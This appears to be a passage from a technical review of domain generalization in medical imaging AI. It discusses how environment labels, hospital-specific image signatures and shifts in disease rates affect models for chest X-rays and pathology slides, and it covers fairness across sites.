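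*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) points out that all these methods need good environments to find the unstable relations, but defining good environments requires knowing which relations are unstable. Its method, UAED, creates environments by transforming the training examples, for instance by rotating images or changing the strength of a correlation. It learns how often to use each transformation while it trains the model.

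The preference here lies in the list of transformations, since a developer who lets the method recolour digits has already decided that colour should not matter. UAED minimizes its objective over the transformations as well as the model. With a penalty on differences in loss between environments, the easiest solution would be to use only one transformation, because a single environment has no differences. UAED therefore needs a term that keeps the choice of transformations close to a preset distribution. EIIL and ZIN avoid this problem by choosing the environments that make the penalty largest.

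### Stable features from another network

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* presents MaskGen, a method for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans when the site labels are missing. MaskGen takes its stable features from anatomix, an existing network trained only on synthetic images, whose output changes little between scanners and types of scan. It does not try to recover the sites.

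1. Run each scan through anatomix without changing that network's weights.
2. Give the segmentation network both the original scan and the anatomix features.
3. During training, blank out randomly chosen input channels, sometimes including the scan itself.

Without the third step, the segmentation network tends to rely on the original scan, which predicts well in training, and to neglect the stable features. Blanking out the scan forces the network to learn to use the stable features. Keeping the scan as an input preserves information that those features lack.

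The paper reports Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 100 for a perfect match. MaskGen had the best score on four of six datasets. For prostate scans from new sites, it scored 84.7 and pooled training scored 83.0. The gap was far larger when the training data came from only five patients, with scores of 64.2 and 27.8. However, MixUp, another method that needs no site labels, reached 53.2 in that setting. The largest gain with full training data was for brain vessels, where the score rose from 24.6 to 47.8 when the model was trained on CT scans and tested on MRI.

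MaskGen needs no site labels because the people who designed the synthetic images already decided what should count as stable. That is reasonable for differences between scanners. But the theory also assumes that the correct outline does not depend on the site once the stable features are known. This assumption fails if doctors at one site draw larger outlines of the prostate than doctors at other sites. The comparison with other methods left out those that need site labels, so it does not show whether such labels would have helped.

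### Labels that mark the wrong division

An accurate label can still divide the data by the wrong variable. Suppose X2's reliability depends on the scanner model, at 95% for model P and 75% for model Q. If hospitals A and B each use both models equally, X2 is right in 85% of patients at both, so comparing the hospitals doesn't reveal the problem. If A takes three-quarters of its images with P and B takes one-quarter, the figures are 90% and 80%, as in the original example. In general, the gap in X2's reliability between the hospitals equals the gap between the scanners times the difference in the share of images each hospital takes with P.

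When labels dilute the difference between environments, the unstable feature is harder to reject. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients. The IRM penalty on a predictor that uses only X2 is also a quarter as large with hospital labels as with scanner labels, so IRM selects the opacity only when the penalty strength λ exceeds about 19, rather than about 5 with scanner labels. Clerical errors also dilute the difference. If the archive assigns 20% of the patients in each of two equally large hospitals to the other one, a difference of 10 points shrinks to 6.

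Dividing the data as finely as possible is not a safe alternative. With 20 patients for each combination of hospital, scanner and month, the measured reliability of the opacity would vary by chance with a standard deviation of almost 10 points. A method that penalizes every difference between groups might then discard a stable feature.

Whether a division is wrong also depends on the method that uses it. Pezeshki and colleagues found that on Colored MNIST, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 10.2% with the recorded environments and 69.5% with those from XRM. The recorded environments failed here for the same reason that hospitals A and B failed as groups, although IRM can use them. On the other six datasets in that comparison, group DRO did better with the recorded groups, averaging 80.9%, compared with 78.6% for those from XRM.

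Creager and colleagues note that medical archives may record the device, hospital and department, and that it is unclear which should define the environments. A developer can divide the data by each in turn and compare how each feature relates to the outcome, or give all of these labels as auxiliary information to Lin and colleagues' method, which searches for the division with the largest contrast. Neither approach can find a difference between scanners if the archive recorded only the hospital and every hospital uses the same mix of scanners.

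## What happens at hospitals the model has not seen

The simplest way to test a medical model is a random split, in which the developer sets aside some patients from the training hospitals and measures accuracy on them. A held-out-hospital test sets aside a whole hospital instead. Comparing the two results shows how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital, but not why. If the cause is an unstable feature, the developer could use the environment labels to find and drop it. If the cause is a new mix of patients, the model needs training that protects the small groups, and if it is a direct environment effect, the developer needs an estimate of how much hospitals differ. Medical studies vary a lot in how well they separate these causes.

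### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early and influential test, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table shows AUROC on images the networks had not trained on.

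| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the best-known result, the AUROC of the network trained on both sources fell from 0.931 on the joint test to 0.815 at a hospital it had not seen. Most of this drop comes from the mix of patients in the joint test. Given the disease rates, about 73% of the image pairs that AUROC compares there match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a healthy case from NIH, and a network can rank these correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

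This trick doesn't work within a single hospital. The joint network scored 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual hospitals it was trained on, so its 0.815 in Indiana is no worse. It also scored highest of the three networks in Indiana, although the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

Comparing a network trained elsewhere with one trained locally, on the same patients, better measures what a model loses at a new hospital. On Mount Sinai's patients, the network trained at NIH scored 0.695 and the local one 0.802, a clear loss. On NIH's patients, the network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.717 and the local one 0.750, a smaller difference with overlapping intervals.

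Another network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

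Even within one hospital, Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. A developer who recorded only the hospital could not have found this unstable feature by comparing environments.

### Making the disease rates differ

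Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use the look of a hospital's images to predict pneumonia. They built five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
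|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks did better at the two training hospitals as the difference in disease rates grew, but this improvement never carried over to Indiana. This is firm evidence that the networks used an unstable feature, since the sets were meant to differ only in disease rates. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because the intervals for the highest and lowest results there overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730).

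Building the set with equal rates also uses the environment label, because sampling equal numbers of cases from each hospital requires knowing each image's hospital and diagnosis, as in group balancing. This set gave the best result in Indiana among the subsampled sets, but its 0.732 is below the 0.815 of the joint network, which trained on all the available images with their natural, very unequal rates. Balancing by discarding images may therefore hurt performance more than it helps. A fair comparison would balance the full dataset by reweighting, which Zech and colleagues did not try.

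The loss between NIH and Mount Sinai in the natural data is harder to attribute. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that recorded pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, and this looser standard than at the other two sources is a direct environment effect. The mix of patients is also new, since most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess which factors produced the hospital-specific biases.

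Differences in disease rates and labelling also make the predicted probabilities less accurate. The calibration slope, ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 across the combinations of training and test hospitals. Zech and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing a threshold for each test set that caught at least 95% of its pneumonia cases. A new hospital without recorded outcomes couldn't choose a threshold this way. Even with such a threshold, the joint network flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 Indiana X-rays that showed no pneumonia.

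### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is the dataset machine learning researchers use most widely to test how models perform at new hospitals. It contains images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. In the WILDS version, models train on images from some of the hospitals and are tested on images from another.

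Results on Camelyon17 suggest that the usual failure is not a direct environment effect. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, pooled training reached 68.6% accuracy at the test hospital, while their in-context network reached 92.0% from a single image. If that hospital had used a very different standard for what counts as a tumour, no rule based on the image alone could have agreed with its labels so often. Differences in labelling can therefore explain at most 8 of the pooled network's 31 points of error, and the rest must come from the features it learned.

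The hospital labels did not produce this improvement. Slavutsky and Blei's random-intercept model does use the labels, but they tested it only with a small network. A test on one hospital also does not show how much a method's accuracy would vary across new hospitals.

The data may also contain fewer distinct environments than the five labels suggest. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report that three of the hospitals used the same scanner model, while the other two each used a different one. When they examined the features that Phikon-v2, a large network trained on tissue images, computes from image patches, they found that patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cluster, and patches from each of the other two formed their own. A developer who trained on those three hospitals would have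 three environment labels but only one scanner model, and could learn little about how scanners change an image.

### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

Phikon-v2 is a *pathology foundation model*, a network that learns general features from a large collection of tissue images, mostly without diagnoses. Developers then train a small classifier on these features for each task. Because the collections come from many laboratories, the features might be unaffected by differences in staining and scanning.

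de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. From the features of Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with only 83.0%. They also proposed a *robustness index*. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated

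number from the same cancer type / number from the same centre,

with both counts added up over all patches. The index exceeds 1 when cancer type matters more than the centre to which patches the model treats as similar. Only one model, Virchow2, passed this mark, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A model can encode the centre without using it to make a diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also looked at classification errors. They used a classifier that labels each patch with the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours responsible for each error. If the centre didn't matter, one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This links the errors to the centre, though only for a classifier that relies directly on similarity.

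Newer and larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a 2026 study, partly by its own researchers, that tested 20 models on about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. The hospital of origin could still be predicted with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that patch's hospital with healthy tissue. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarizes an earlier report of this work, models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Correcting the colours and the features afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

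Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how strongly the centre affects diagnoses of whole slides. They took four cancer datasets, kept two centres from each, and trained classifiers on the features of six foundation models. In the training slides, they varied the correlation between centre and diagnosis in five steps from 0 to 1. The test slides always had a correlation of 0. If the centres and diagnoses are equally common, the correlation V and the share r of slides in which the centre matches the diagnosis are related by

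V = 2r − 1,

so the scanner mark in the pneumonia example, which agrees with the outcome in 85% of the pooled training data, corresponds to a V of 0.7.

Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose. Averaged over all correlation levels and the four datasets, accuracy was between 65.3% and 85.0%, depending on the foundation model and on how the classifier combined the patches of a slide, compared with 50% for guessing. Both centres appear in training and testing, so the test set is a new mix of groups formed by centre and diagnosis. The unstable feature is the centre's visual signature. The evidence is strong because the experimenters controlled the correlation and kept the number of training slides fixed.

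Another tested use of the environment label, ComBat, estimates how each centre shifts and rescales the features, then removes these differences. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons, and by 0.63 points on average across all 48. It often raised the score on the Camelyon data, once by 7.8 points, but almost always lowered it on a breast cancer dataset, once by 8.5 points. When most tumours of one type come from one centre, correcting for the centre can easily remove information about the tumour too. At a correlation of 1 between centre and diagnosis, every slide with a given diagnosis comes from the same centre, so the environment label cannot help.

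Filiot and colleagues changed the foundation models themselves by training them further. This raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, on a later version of the index than the one de Jong and colleagues used. Before the additional training, Phikon-v2 grouped patches from the five Camelyon hospitals by hospital and not at all by the presence of a tumour. Afterwards it grouped them by the presence of a tumour and not by hospital, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the additional training. The models' average scores on other pathology tasks also rose. These results suggest that a model can learn to ignore the signatures of new hospitals, but the researchers work for the company that developed the method, and the index measures how features are arranged rather than how many diagnoses are wrong.

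### The same tissue on several scanners

In all of these studies, patients from different hospitals may differ in unrecorded ways. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, avoided this problem by imaging each patient's tumour more than once. For each of 2,875 patients with colorectal cancer, a British laboratory prepared and scanned one slide, and a Norwegian laboratory stained a second slide from the same tumour and scanned it on five machines.

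Researchers trained classifiers on the features of eight foundation models to predict whether a patient would have a good or poor outcome, then compared the predictions for different images of the same patient. The predictions agreed in 90% to 93% of pairs for six of the models, about 86% for Phikon-v2, and about 80% for Hibou-L. Both images in a pair come from the same patient, with the same true outcome, so neither a new mix of patients nor a different diagnostic standard can explain the disagreement. For the five scans of one slide, the tissue is also identical. This is the clearest evidence that predictions depend on how a laboratory produces its images.

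Their remedy uses the scanner labels in an unusually direct way. During training, the classifier receives images of the same tissue from several scanners, and the loss includes two extra penalties:

- one for giving the same area of tissue different features on different scanners,
- one for giving the same slide different predictions.

IRM and V-REx compare whole environments, which may contain different kinds of patients. The penalties here compare each patient only with themselves, so they don't discourage the classifier from using real differences between hospitals' patients. At deployment the classifier needs only one image.

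The penalties raised agreement above 95% for six of the eight models, and predictions of patient outcomes stayed about as accurate or improved. The benefit was larger in a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2's features, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement from 83% to 97%, and accuracy improved significantly for all eight models. This is a rare case in which using environment information clearly beat conventional training on a medical task.

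The method requires scans of the same slides from several machines, which an ordinary archive from several hospitals doesn't include. Developers must also tune the strength of the penalties, because accuracy falls again when the penalties are too strong, and the best setting varied from 7.5 to 150 between models and tasks. Results from the five Norwegian scanners don't show how the classifiers would respond to an unfamiliar machine. The British slides are closer to a test at a new hospital, because another laboratory cut, stained and scanned them.

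### Fairness at the training site and elsewhere

A model can keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital and still become worse for one group of patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), using six collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The labels in their study are demographic groups, such as sex, age and race, rather than hospitals. The journal version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, appeared in June 2024.

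They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston for four diagnostic tasks, comparing pooled training with five alternatives, including group DRO, balanced resampling and feature matching with DANN. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease. With pooled training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap at the training site while keeping a similar AUROC.

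The networks also encoded demographic information that they were not trained to predict. The easier it was to recover a patient's group from the features, the larger the unfairness at the training site tended to be, with correlations of up to 0.82. This is consistent with the networks using the information as a shortcut, but does not prove that they did.

The networks with the highest AUROC in Boston usually also had the highest AUROC at new sites, but fairness transferred less reliably. Yang and colleagues compared each network's fairness in Boston with its fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient group. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would have worked well. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended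 to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were positive but weak. The networks that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. A developer can measure how much of this information a network encodes before deployment, using only group labels from the training hospital.

One of their examples shows what kind of shift can be ruled out. A network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays that show no disease was equally reliable for both sexes there. In Boston, the share of ill patients whom it wrongly called healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men. Each of these rates describes only ill patients of one sex, so a difference in the proportions of women and of ill patients could not alone have changed them, and something must have changed within the groups.

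That change could be in the patients, the images or the labels. The share of X-rays labelled as free of disease was 10.0% at Stanford and 39.8% in Boston. This large difference could reflect sicker patients at Stanford or a different way of labelling. Yang and colleagues divide the change in fairness between the groups, but this does not identify its cause. Training for the worst demographic group would not guarantee fairness in either case, because its guarantee holds only if the groups themselves stay the same.

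### Testing on a held-out hospital

Predictions from patient records may lose less accuracy at a new hospital than predictions from images, because a short list of clinical measurements contains fewer clues to which hospital it came from. Bouwmeester and colleagues tested on new anaesthetists at the same hospital, and Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested on new patients from the same four hospital systems, so neither study can confirm this.

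A stronger test would leave out each hospital in turn, train on the others and report every result separately. Training a local model at the held-out hospital and testing both models on the same patients, as in the comparison between NIH and Mount Sinai, would help show whether accuracy dropped only because the new hospital's patients are harder to diagnose. AUROC should be calculated within each hospital, because a model can get a high pooled score by identifying which hospital each patient came from.

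The held-out hospital also needs enough patients with the disease. Indiana supplied 3,807 X-rays but only 39 pneumonia cases, so the margin of error for the joint network was ±0.07. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, reducing it to ±0.02 would take about 480 cases, or 48,000 X-rays at Indiana's pneumonia rate.
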